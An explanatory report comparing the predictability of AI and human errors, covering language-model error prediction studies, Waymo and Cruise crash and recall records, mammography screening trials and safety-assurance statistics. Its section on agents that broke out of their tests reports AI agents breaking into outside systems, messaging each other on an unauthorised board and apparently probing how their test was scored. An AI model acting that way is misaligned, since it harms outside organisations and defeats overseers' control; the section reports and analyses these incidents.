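People generalised in fairly regular ways. A small language model, BERT, learned to predict when they would change their estimate, with an AUC of 0.81. A simpler method that used only whether the first answer was right scored 0.60. BERT also predicted that people would revise their estimates more often after a wrong answer than after a right one (46% against 32%).

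These inferences were often wrong. Llama-2 70B correctly worked out where one football player ended up after a series of swaps, then failed on an almost identical puzzle. People who had seen the first answer became more confident that the model would solve the second puzzle, which would have been reasonable if it were a person.

Because of such inferences, a more capable model can perform worse in practice. Vafa and colleagues give the example of one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user might ask the first model only arithmetic questions and always get the right answer. The same user might ask the second model about all three subjects and, if the questions are evenly divided, get a wrong answer a third of the time.

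To look for this effect in real models, the researchers compared people's likely expectations with the results of eight models. They scored each question as

y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b),

where y is 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong, and b is the person's estimated chance of success. A higher α puts more weight on wrong answers. Setting α to 1 suits someone who uses a model whenever success seems more likely than not, and setting it to 99 suits someone who wants to be 99% sure. After rescaling so that the maximum was 1, GPT-4 had the best score for the first user (0.569) and the worst for the second (0.379).

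The ranking for the cautious user is weak evidence, because the other seven models scored between 0.381 and 0.392 and the researchers sampled only 500 pairs of questions. For this user, the score depends almost entirely on wrong answers. The results imply that people would have given those answers a little over a 60% chance of being right, whichever model produced them. It is therefore safer to conclude that GPT-4's greater ability did not help people foresee its errors than to conclude that it made them much worse at foreseeing them.

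The expectations also came from BERT, which was used to imitate people who had seen only one answer. Users now have more experience with language models, and Vafa and colleagues expected that the way people generalise might change.

### Failures on easy questions

People might still predict errors by judging how hard a question is. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested this with 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. The questions covered addition, anagrams, geography, science and practical tasks such as rearranging a schedule. The researchers surveyed people on how likely an average person was to fail each question, and used the answers to rate its difficulty from 0 to 100.

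Models generally did worse on questions that people considered harder, so people's sense of difficulty helps to predict errors. But it rarely identified questions easy enough for the models to answer reliably. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, and no LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy on the easiest questions. GPT-4 came close to reliability on easier questions only in science, where its answers were almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

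The researchers also counted how often models avoided a question, for example by declining to answer or producing text that was not an answer. The early models did this often. Models trained further to follow instructions usually gave an answer, but many of those answers were plausible and wrong. Avoidance almost disappeared in GPT-4, and across the models it seldom rose as fast as errors when questions became harder. Much of the early avoidance was irrelevant text rather than an admission of ignorance, so its decline was not simply a loss of self-knowledge.

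In a second survey, people checked the models' answers and often accepted wrong ones, even on questions they recognised as difficult. They caught errors reliably only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, which are simple to check. Spotting an error is a different skill from predicting one, but users who can do neither have little protection against wrong answers.

These models are now old, and the study excluded models that reason at length or use other software. Recent models do much better on easy questions but still miss some. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, missed about 5% of van Noord and Voors' Dutch puzzles that all three people had solved.

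### Predictors trained on what a question demands

A program can use more information than a general impression of difficulty. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, built predictors that use the abilities and knowledge a question requires. They worked as follows:

1. The researchers wrote 18 rating scales, most of them for abilities such as logical reasoning or for areas of knowledge such as natural science. Each runs from 0 (not needed) to 5 or more. A further measure records how hard the answer is to guess.
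2. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on these scales. Its ratings agreed well with those of five people on a sample.
3. Fifteen language models answered the questions.
4. For each model, a program learned to estimate the chance of a correct answer from the question's 19 ratings. It used a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees.
5. The researchers tested each program on questions it had not been trained on.

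The ratings can also explain a failure. The researchers estimated a model's ability on each scale as the level at which it would get half the questions right. One version of DeepSeek-R1 had abilities of 4.2 to 4.5 on three reasoning scales. It scored 90.5% on school mathematics problems that typically required levels of 0 to 2, but 13.3% on olympiad problems that required levels of about 4 or 5.

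Zhou and colleagues compared their predictors with two alternatives that worked directly from the question's text. One was a language model trained for the purpose, and the other used embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. The table gives the AUC, which here is the chance that a predictor rates a question the tested model got right above one it got wrong. The averages give more weight to the more accurate models.

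| Test questions | Demand ratings | Trained language model | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| From new tasks | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

On familiar tasks, the trained language model did as well as the ratings. On new benchmarks, it did worse than the ratings, and the embeddings did slightly worse than guessing. The text-based predictors may have learned to recognise the benchmark rather than the difficulty of the question, much as the pneumonia network learned to recognise hospitals.

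The ratings were also less predictive on new benchmarks, especially for models that reason before answering. In the 2025 preprint of the same paper, the AUC for GPT-4o fell from 0.882 on familiar tasks to 0.826 on new benchmarks, while the AUC for OpenAI's o1 fell from 0.853 to 0.710. The researchers attribute such declines partly to benchmarks that make very different demands and partly to a shortage of questions hard enough to challenge the best models.

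A predictor with an AUC of 0.85 can be useful without making a model safe. Suppose that a model answers 84.3% of questions correctly, as o1 did, and that the predictor's scores for right and wrong answers form two bell curves of equal width. If a user rejects the 20% of questions with the highest predicted risk of error, the error rate falls from about 16% on all questions to about 7% on the rest. With an AUC of 0.71, it falls only to about 11% or 12%.

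The predictors were also well calibrated, with estimated chances of success that differed from the actual success rates by an average of about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks. But a predictor can be well calibrated without identifying which questions a model will fail on. For example, a predictor that gave o1 an 84.3% chance on every question would be perfectly calibrated on average but have an AUC of 0.5.

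These results show that errors on benchmark questions follow patterns that a program can learn and people can understand. They leave open how well the method would work for long tasks with many steps, or for inputs designed to cause errors. Researchers can train a predictor for a new model only after the model has answered many of the questions.

### Whether the model signals doubt

A model's own confidence could warn users of likely errors without a separate predictor. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI found that the probabilities GPT-4 gave its answers to multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before the final stages of training, but less closely afterwards. A model can therefore contain information about its likely errors that the finished version conveys poorly.

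Developers can also train models to decline to answer more often. In *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI compared two of its models on short factual questions. The older o4-mini declined to answer 1% of them and got 75% wrong, while GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and got 26% wrong. Their accuracy was similar, at 24% and 22%. The drop in avoidance up to GPT-4 was therefore not an inevitable result of progress. However, more than half of the answers GPT-5-thinking-mini gave were still wrong.

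In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that people who read language models' usual explanations overestimated the accuracy of the models' answers. Longer explanations made people more confident even though the answers were no more accurate. People's estimates improved when the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence.

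This partly supports Schneier and Sanders's complaint that models sound equally sure whether they are right or wrong. But part of the problem is how models express doubt, since their underlying probabilities can still be informative.

### The same mistake or a different one each time

Asking a model the same question several times can also reveal doubt, but only if its wrong answers vary. Statisticians divide error into bias, which stays the same on every attempt, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next:

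average squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose that the right answer to a question is 100 and three models each answer it many times.

| Answers | Average answer | Bias² | Variance | Average squared error | Share due to variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 110 | 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| 98 or 114, equally often | 106 | 36 | 64 | 100 | 64% |
| 90 or 110, equally often | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |

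All three models are equally inaccurate by this measure. Averaging many answers would remove all of the third model's error, part of the second's, and none of the first's. A user could even mistake the first model's perfect consistency for accuracy.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues measured the share of models' error that was due to variance. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on multiple-choice questions, software repairs and safety questions, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. For multiple-choice questions, they calculated this share from the probabilities the model assigned to the options.

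The share of error due to variance was larger when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This is partly because harder questions take longer, but the pattern also appeared among attempts at the same question, where longer attempts were less consistent than shorter ones although their accuracy was similar. An unusually long attempt may therefore indicate that another attempt would give a different answer. Length itself may not cause the inconsistency, because setting models to reason for longer slightly reduced the share due to variance for all of them except Claude Sonnet 4.

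Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors than smaller ones. Their errors were more consistent on easy questions and tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a step-by-step mathematical procedure. As these networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced systems are more likely to fail through inconsistent behaviour, like industrial accidents, than by consistently pursuing a wrong goal. One objection is that variance can make up a larger share of a model's error even as the model becomes much more consistent. For example, if total error falls from 100 to 10 and variance falls from 50 to 8, the share due to variance rises from 50% to 80%.

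A stable goal can also produce varied results, just as a chess player who always wants to win may play different moves in the same position. The researchers acknowledge that their tasks had clear goals. They expect that if developers accidentally reward the wrong behaviour in training, the resulting bias will dominate as other errors shrink.

There is stronger evidence that averaging repeated answers reduces inconsistency. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers to science questions, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. Averaging is less useful for irreversible actions, such as sending a payment.

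Testing a model only once can also miss inconsistent failures. *Beyond accuracy: evaluating the reliability of large language models for medical assessment* describes testing twelve models three times each. Several were almost perfect whenever they completed the task but failed entirely on at least one run.

### How well people predict and judge themselves

People are far from perfect at predicting one another's errors. Südkamp, Kaiser and Möller (2012) combined 75 studies in *Accuracy of Teachers' Judgments of Students' Academic Achievement* and found an average correlation of 0.63 between teachers' judgements and students' results. Predicting performance on individual questions is harder. In *Teachers' Ability to Estimate Item Difficulty*, Impara and Plake (1998) asked 26 teachers how their own students would do on each question of a science test and found the estimates were not very accurate.

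Human confidence is also an imperfect guide, although a person who says "I don't know" gives useful information. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1977), in *Knowing with Certainty*, found that people who were certain of an answer to a general-knowledge question were wrong too often to justify that certainty. Many were willing to bet money on their confidence.

People are inconsistent too, and did not repeat every error when Studdiford and Lupyan asked them the same questions again. *The Hot Mess of AI* includes a survey in which one group ranked people, animals, organisations and AI models by intelligence and another ranked them by how incoherently they behave. The second group tended to rate as less coherent those that the first group considered more intelligent, although the survey recorded opinions and did not measure behaviour.

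None of these results shows whether people or models are easier to predict. The teachers knew their students and judged schoolwork, whereas the participants in the study by Vafa and colleagues judged an unnamed model from one answer. In a fair comparison, the same observers would predict the errors of people and models on the same questions, after seeing the same number of answers from each.

### Whether AI errors cluster

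Language models' errors clustered around particular topics at the time Schneier and Sanders claimed that AI errors do not. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 98.9% on date calculations and 27.2% on chemistry tasks, and their predictor, which was based on the questions, reached an AUC of 0.882 for that model. If the model's errors had been spread evenly, it would have done about equally well on every benchmark, and no such predictor could have reached an AUC much above 0.5.

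Japanese quiz questions show a narrower cluster that several models share. Sugiura and colleagues also tested two other models, and both shared GPT-4o's weakness on questions whose answers had no Wikipedia entry:

| | Errors when the answer had an article | Errors when it had no entry |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.4% | 12.7% |
| Sarashina2 70B | 6.2% | 18.4% |
| Swallow 70B | 8.3% | 29.3% |

The three models learned from different mixtures of English and Japanese text, but someone who had found this weakness in one could have predicted it in the others. This is evidence against the idea that variety among networks makes their failures unpredictable, although it covers only one kind of question.

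The weaker claim that errors also occur where people do not expect them still holds. Sugiura and colleagues describe a question about a portable light whose name comes from the Greek word for "torch". About two-thirds of quiz players correctly answered "lantern", but GPT-4o often answered "torch", which few users would think to check.

Human errors may cluster more strongly than those of models, as Schneier and Sanders believe, because people specialise. But this difference would come from education, and would not show that sharing one brain design makes human failures more predictable than those of networks, which have many designs.

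## Evidence from systems in use and from incidents

People and systems containing neural networks both drive cars and screen for breast cancer, so accident records and clinical trials allow some comparison of their failures. A driverless car uses networks to recognise objects and predict how other road users will move, but it also relies on maps, conventional programs and remote staff. Some of the failures in its record may therefore come from outside the networks.

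### Crash rates of driverless cars

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares human drivers with cars that Waymo, a sister company of Google, operated without a human driver on board. This is the most recent independent comparison, made by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, and it has not yet been peer-reviewed. The study covers about 50 million Waymo miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024, and 222 billion miles driven by humans in the same areas. Both figures exclude freeways, which the driverless cars did not use at the time.

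The main difficulty was counting the same kinds of crash for Waymo and for human drivers. Operators of driverless cars had to report even slight contact to the federal government, whereas more than half of human drivers' crashes are never reported to the police. The researchers therefore read the operator's description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. They counted doubtful cases against Waymo and found 64 crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The table gives the rates for selected types of crash, some of which overlap. A ratio below 1 means that Waymo had the lower rate.

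| | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | People, per million miles | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Hitting the vehicle in front | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Being hit from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Side-on or at an angle | 23 | 0.46 | 1.18 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
| Only one vehicle involved | 4 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.15 (0.06–0.40) |
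| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

The overall difference is much too large to be due to chance, but there were too few crashes with cyclists to say whether Waymo or human drivers did better at avoiding them. Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% below it in San Francisco.

Waymo's rate of crashes causing injury was 81% lower than human drivers', partly because about half of its cars in the 64 crashes were empty. None of the crashes was fatal, but this is weak evidence that Waymo's cars have a lower rate of fatal crashes. Human drivers have about one fatal crash per 50 million miles, so an average driver would have about a one-in-three chance of having none over that distance.

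The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a lower rate does not show that Waymo's cars drive better than a sober, attentive person.

A peer-reviewed study by Waymo's own researchers (Kusano et al., 2025) covered 56.7 million miles and also found fewer crashes than with human drivers. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo has since published figures covering about 271 million miles up to June 2026. It claims 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag inflated and 95% fewer with serious or fatal injuries.

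### Differences in the kinds of crash

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared the types of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have, which is a separate question from how often they crash. Single-vehicle crashes, and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. The comparison didn't require mileage data, so it could include every company that reports to the government.

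In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle only about 0.12 times as often as they were hit. In rear-end crashes between human drivers, that ratio is 1, because each crash has one driver who hits and one who is hit. In several other kinds of crash, though not in rear-end ones, driverless cars were much more likely than human-driven cars to be stationary at impact. When two vehicles on crossing paths collided, the driverless car was stationary in 20% of cases, compared with 0.4% for a human-driven car in the same position. Being hit while stationary is often the other driver's mistake, although stopping in an unexpected place can contribute.

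The records are less informative about how driverless systems differ from one another. Teoh and colleagues listed 41 comparable crashes for Cruise, then owned by General Motors. Side-on collisions made up 29% of Cruise's crashes and 17% of Waymo's, and reversing crashes made up 12% and 2%. However, these differences may reflect the streets more than the designs of the systems, because most of Cruise's crashes happened in San Francisco in 2023, while about half of Waymo's happened in Phoenix.

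### The Cruise dragging case

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran her over, stopped, and then drove on with her trapped underneath. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the events from investigations that Cruise had commissioned:

1. The Cruise car tracked the woman as she crossed its lane and stopped in the next one. Its own forecasts for her and the other car were consistent with a collision, but the software did not consider that the two might collide.
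2. The other car hit her. The Cruise car's software then lost track of her, apart from brief detections.
3. She entered the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before it reached her. Immediate braking would have avoided contact, but the car hit her at 18.6 mph.
4. The software misclassified the crash as a side impact. After a fraction of a second at a standstill, the car began to pull over to the side of the road, a manoeuvre intended to make it safer after a crash.
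5. It dragged her about 20 feet. It stopped because the software detected abnormal wheel movement, without recognising that she was there. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

The technical investigation acknowledged that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and not driven on without checking. People do sometimes abandon someone they have injured, as the driver who first hit the woman did, but others can easily imagine the fear behind it. The Cruise car was carrying out a safety routine in a situation it had misread, even though its own cameras had captured some of the evidence.

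Cruise recalled the software. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), which Cruise submitted to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, lists 950 vehicles and estimates that all of them had the defect. The company calculated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*.

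A failure this rare hardly affects an average crash rate. If Waymo's cars had shared the defect, it would have caused at most about five extra collisions over the 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues studied. That would have raised Waymo's total from 64 to 69 and left its crash rate 66% below the human one. A system can therefore be much safer than people on average while sometimes injuring someone in a way that an attentive driver would not.

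### Waymo cars and school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars in Austin repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, traces the problem to a software release of 20 August. Waymo had designed its cars not to obstruct buses, and the release changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. As a result, the software could determine that a car stopped for a school bus was blocking the bus, and start the car moving again.

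The feature designed to keep cars from obstructing buses had not previously caused this behaviour. Someone who had studied the cars closely in July would have had no reason to expect the failure in September. It became easier to predict once Waymo's engineers noticed a rise in such incidents and found the cause in October. Waymo began installing a correction on 5 November and had updated all 3,067 vehicles by 17 November. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

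Incidents continued after the correction. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes one from 12 January 2026. A Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus. It sent a remote staff member a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals, and the person wrongly answered "No". The car then passed the bus. Five other vehicles also passed it, four of them while the Waymo car was waiting.

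People therefore made the same kind of error in the same place, and one of them caused the Waymo car's error. Waymo says its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers, but its recall report gives no error rates for either. A fair comparison would require knowing how many stopped buses each group encountered.

The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that in November 2026 the regulator began examining whether the correction was adequate, because most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo installed it. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. The later incidents may have more than one cause, and the January case suggests that human advice is one of them.

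### Why identical copies can fail together

Waymo estimated that the school bus fault affected 100% of its driverless vehicles. This means that any car in the fleet could have made the same mistake, but only in certain circumstances.

Shared faults change how failures are distributed, even if the average stays the same. Suppose that a fleet has N cars, each car has a chance p of failing in some unusual event, and ρ is the correlation between the failures of any two cars. The average number of failures is N × p, whatever ρ is. The variance from one event to the next is

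N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ].

If each of 1,000 cars has a 1% chance of failing in an event, ten fail on average. If their failures are unrelated, the standard deviation is about 3, so an event in which 30 cars fail is extremely unlikely. If the correlation between failures, ρ, is only 0.1, the standard deviation rises to about 32. If ρ is 1, no cars fail in 99% of events, and all 1,000 fail in the remaining 1%.

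Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that Waymo's cars froze and blocked other traffic during a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025 because the traffic lights were out. One driver hesitating at a dark junction is a nuisance, but many cars hesitating for the same reason can obstruct a city when emergency services most need its streets.

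A fault can also persist through many versions of the software. In April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected water on a flooded road with a 40 mph limit and slowed down but did not stop. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles with two generations of Waymo's system, going back to March 2022. Waymo first responded by keeping its cars away from fast roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. People also drive into flood water, so this failure is not unique to machines.

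Identical software also lets errors be corrected faster, although an inadequate correction reaches the whole fleet too. Waymo could change every car within days, whereas a campaign to stop people driving into flood water has to persuade them one at a time.

Human drivers can also make the same mistake at the same time. Fog can cause dozens of them to misjudge their speed and crash into one another on the same road. But drivers differ in caution, experience and eyesight, so some slow down in time.

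### Breast cancer screening

The Swedish trial MASAI provides a better-controlled comparison. Researchers randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the standard kind, two radiologists examined each mammogram. In the other, software scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10, and one radiologist examined those that scored 1 to 9, while two examined those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to see.

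Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the trial's main results in The Lancet in January 2026. They counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial showed that screening with the software was not appreciably worse by this measure, but did not show that it was better. Screening with the software found 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. An earlier analysis of the trial found that the software reduced the number of readings by 44%.

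MASAI compared radiologists who had software with radiologists who did not, so it cannot show how the software would perform on its own. It also tested only one program in one country's screening service.

An older Norwegian study gives a better idea of which cancers radiologists and software each miss. Larsen, Aglen and colleagues (2022) ran software on nearly 123,000 mammograms that radiologists had already examined. The software also used a scale of 1 to 10, and it placed roughly a tenth of the mammograms in the top category.

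| | Cancers | In the software's top category |
|---|---|---|
| Found by radiologists at screening | 752 | 653 (86.8%) |
| Diagnosed between screenings | 205 | 92 (44.9%) |

If a service had looked only at mammograms in the top category, it would have missed 99 cancers that the radiologists found. But that category also contained 92 of the interval cancers, compared with about 20 expected by chance. People and software therefore miss partly different cancers, which helps explain why they can work well together. However, a high score is only a warning, and a radiologist might have looked at the marked area and still dismissed it. Some of the interval cancers may also have been invisible or absent at the time of screening. Dense breast tissue can hide a tumour from both people and software.

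Programs also differ from one another. Salim, Wåhlin and colleagues (2020) tested three commercial programs on the same Swedish mammograms, with each set to raise as many false alarms as the radiologists who read them first. The best program found 81.9% of the cancers and the other two about 67%, while the first readers found 77.4%. These versions are now old, and the readers' figure is an average over radiologists whose individual results differ. The study still shows that one program's results are weak evidence of how many cancers another will miss.

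### AI agents that broke out of their tests

AI agents are language models that use software tools to carry out a task in many steps. Several incidents in 2026 involved agents that developers were testing for hacking skills. These incidents are case reports, so they cannot show how often such failures occur, and nobody has given the same tests to people.

In July, agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but had exchanged messages on a shared board that OpenAI had not authorised. Anthropic disclosed that summer that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during misconfigured tests.

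The agents' similar behavior has several possible explanations. All the agents in the first incident came from one developer, and they could share what they discovered. The 700 are therefore better counted as one failure that spread than as 700 separate failures. Their common origin did not make all the agents behave alike, since about 500 did not join.

Systems from two companies failed in similar ways, although the companies used different models. They may have trained those models on similar text, but the tests themselves may explain more of the similarity. Both companies had asked their models to break into computers, and in both cases the models could reach real ones. METR thought that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to find out how the test was scored. Any capable system, whatever its design, might try this if its goal is a high score and nothing prevents it.

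The timing may be partly coincidence. Some of Anthropic's incidents dated from April, well before the attack on Hugging Face. If one company's disclosure leads others to search their records, unrelated events can be reported together and look like a sudden increase. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to run models from several developers in the same faulty test, then run one model in tests with different faults.

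People also fail in the same way when they are put in the same situation. In *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, Stanley Milgram (1963) told 40 men to give another person what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks, and 26 continued to the highest level. In a later version, the experimenter gave the orders by telephone, and only about a fifth continued to that level. In experiments by Solomon Asch in the 1950s, people judging the length of lines made almost no mistakes on their own, but gave the wrong answer about a third of the time after everyone else in the group had given it. About a quarter of the participants never followed the group.

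The experiments show that ordinary people with different histories can fail together because of their circumstances or because they influence one another. The OpenAI agents also shared a situation and could influence one another, so their common origin may not be the main reason so many of them joined. The proportions, 700 of 1,200 agents and 26 of 40 men, can't be meaningfully compared because the tasks have nothing in common.

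### What the records leave out

Companies write many of the records themselves. Issues in Science and Technology's *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* recounts that Cruise's initial crash report omitted that its car had dragged a pedestrian. Less serious omissions are common. Jang used a language model to classify the written descriptions of driverless crashes and compared the results with other fields on the same forms. Of the 512 crashes whose forms named a police agency, the model classified 237 as crashes where nobody would have called the police, because the descriptions never mentioned them. In 26 cases, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle. The model classified only 7 of these correctly, apparently because it relied on the company's wording.

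Few companies publish how far their cars drive, so researchers cannot calculate most companies' crash rates. Teoh and colleagues had to rely on Waymo's own mileage figures. The public does not know how many similar tests of AI agents ended without a break-in. Failures that leave traces at another organisation are also easier to learn of than those that stay within the developer's own computers.

The systems also change. About 80% of the Waymo miles in the study by Teoh and colleagues were driven in 2024, before the release that caused the school bus incidents. Waymo replaced the software in its whole fleet several times after the period in which those 64 crashes happened.

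## What the evidence means for safety assurance

Safety assurance means justifying confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The evidence required depends on how much people already know about how such systems fail. They know a great deal about how human drivers and doctors fail, so a short test adds enough evidence to justify a licence. Developers of a neural network usually have to supply most of that knowledge themselves.

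### Why a short test can license a person

A driving test lasts less than an hour and may include no ice, burst tyres or children running into the road. Kalra (2017), in *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits*, told a committee of the US Congress that passing such a test does not prove that someone will be a safe driver, although society accepts it as sufficient. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, explain that relying on the test works because licensing also covers judgement indirectly, through a minimum age, supervised practice and the examiner's impression. A skilled twelve-year-old, for example, might pass the practical test but would be too young for a licence. Long experience of human development supports these rules.

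A calculation shows how much this background knowledge contributes. A Beta(a, b) distribution can describe an examiner's beliefs about an unknown failure rate, and the expected rate is then a / (a + b). Each trial without an error adds 1 to b, and each error adds 1 to a. Suppose a person and an unfamiliar system both complete 40 trials without an error.

| | Expected failure rate before the test | After 40 error-free trials | 95% sure that the rate is below |
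|---|---|---|---|
| Person from a well-known population, Beta(1, 999) | 0.1% | 0.096% | 0.29% |
| Unknown system, Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 2.4% | 7.0% |

The person and the system performed equally well, but the examiner should expect about 25 times as many failures from the system. The prior for the person is equivalent to 998 error-free trials, so the system would need 1,038 error-free trials to reach the same estimated failure rate.

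A driving test mainly catches candidates who are not ready. It hardly changes the estimate of a typical candidate's error rate. Suppose 80% of candidates are prepared and make an error in 0.1% of trials, while the other 20% are unprepared and make an error in 10%. If passing requires 40 trials without an error, about 1.5% of the unprepared candidates would pass, and only about one in 260 of those who pass would be unprepared. The test works because examiners know what unprepared drivers get wrong. A network might handle everything in the test perfectly but fail in a situation that no examiner thought to include.

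Examiners also cannot assume that a system that handles a hard situation will handle an easier one. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found that autopilots had some safety failures in cases that were not among the most critical. In another test, an autopilot merged safely ahead of a car that was 35 metres from the merge point, but waited when a second car followed at 45 metres. The second car should have made no difference. Waiting was harmless, but the example shows that a result may not carry over to a nearly identical case.

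Driving tests still have some use for machines despite these problems, since a system that fails a basic test is clearly not ready. Fortune (2024) reported that the engineer Henry Liu had proposed a driver's test for autonomous vehicles. He noted that third parties already ran basic tests in Europe and China, while the United States relied on companies to certify their own vehicles. Scientific American describes a similar idea, in which human test drivers and driving software would face the same situations, including after software updates.

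Passing a professional exam is also weak evidence that a network can be trusted. Examiners can sample a few topics because a student who has mastered advanced material usually knows the basics. Language models often get advanced questions right but basic ones wrong, and they may have seen the exam questions in training. Even doctors who have passed their exams need supervised practice before they can work alone.

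A higher exam score does not always mean safer answers. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions and had a radiologist label the wrong options that could harm a patient. When the models received reports from a multi-step search of a medical reference site instead of the results of a simple search, their average accuracy rose from 76.0% to 78.1%. But the share of answers that were wrong, dangerous and consistently repeated also rose, from 5.7% to 8.0%.

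### Evidence that could justify trust in a network

Beta(1, 1) is too pessimistic for most networks, because developers know something about them before the final test. A long record of similar networks doing the same job would be the closest equivalent to an examiner's knowledge of people. But a new random seed can change how a network handles unfamiliar pictures, and a software release introduced a fault in how Waymo's cars behaved around school buses. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) had already judged that using data from earlier versions of a learned component as evidence for a new one would probably be infeasible, because it is hard to explain how such components reach their results.

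In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) suggest basing prior confidence in a vehicle's safety partly on components that do not learn. For example, a car can have a separate backup system that brings it to a safe stop, which engineers can verify by conventional methods because it is relatively simple. However, the backup's chance of success depends on the kinds of danger the network creates, so updating the network can make the backup less effective.

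*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) notes that simulated driving without failures can also strengthen the prior if the simulator is realistic. Programs that predict a model's failures are less useful at this stage because they must first learn from many of that model's answers.

### Proof by testing

Developers can also try to prove safety by testing alone. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, n must be large enough to reduce this chance to 5%:

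n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p.

No failures in n trials therefore means a failure rate of at most about 3/n, at 95% confidence.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this to autonomous cars. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death during the test would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Estimating a death rate of this size to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

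By June 2026, Waymo's fleet had covered almost 275 million miles without a human driver, but it reached that total only after the cars had begun carrying passengers, and over many versions of the software. Kalra and Paddock argued that developers could not prove safety this way before release.

Prior evidence can reduce the distance considerably. Zhao and colleagues supposed that a company aims to build a car with a death rate g, a hundredth of the human rate h. Let θ be an assessor's confidence before road testing that the car has met this goal. The researchers then made the most pessimistic assumption consistent with θ, that a car that misses the goal is only just worse than human drivers and therefore hard to tell from an acceptable one. After n miles without a death, the odds that the car has met the goal are about

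[θ / (1 − θ)] × e^(n(h − g)).

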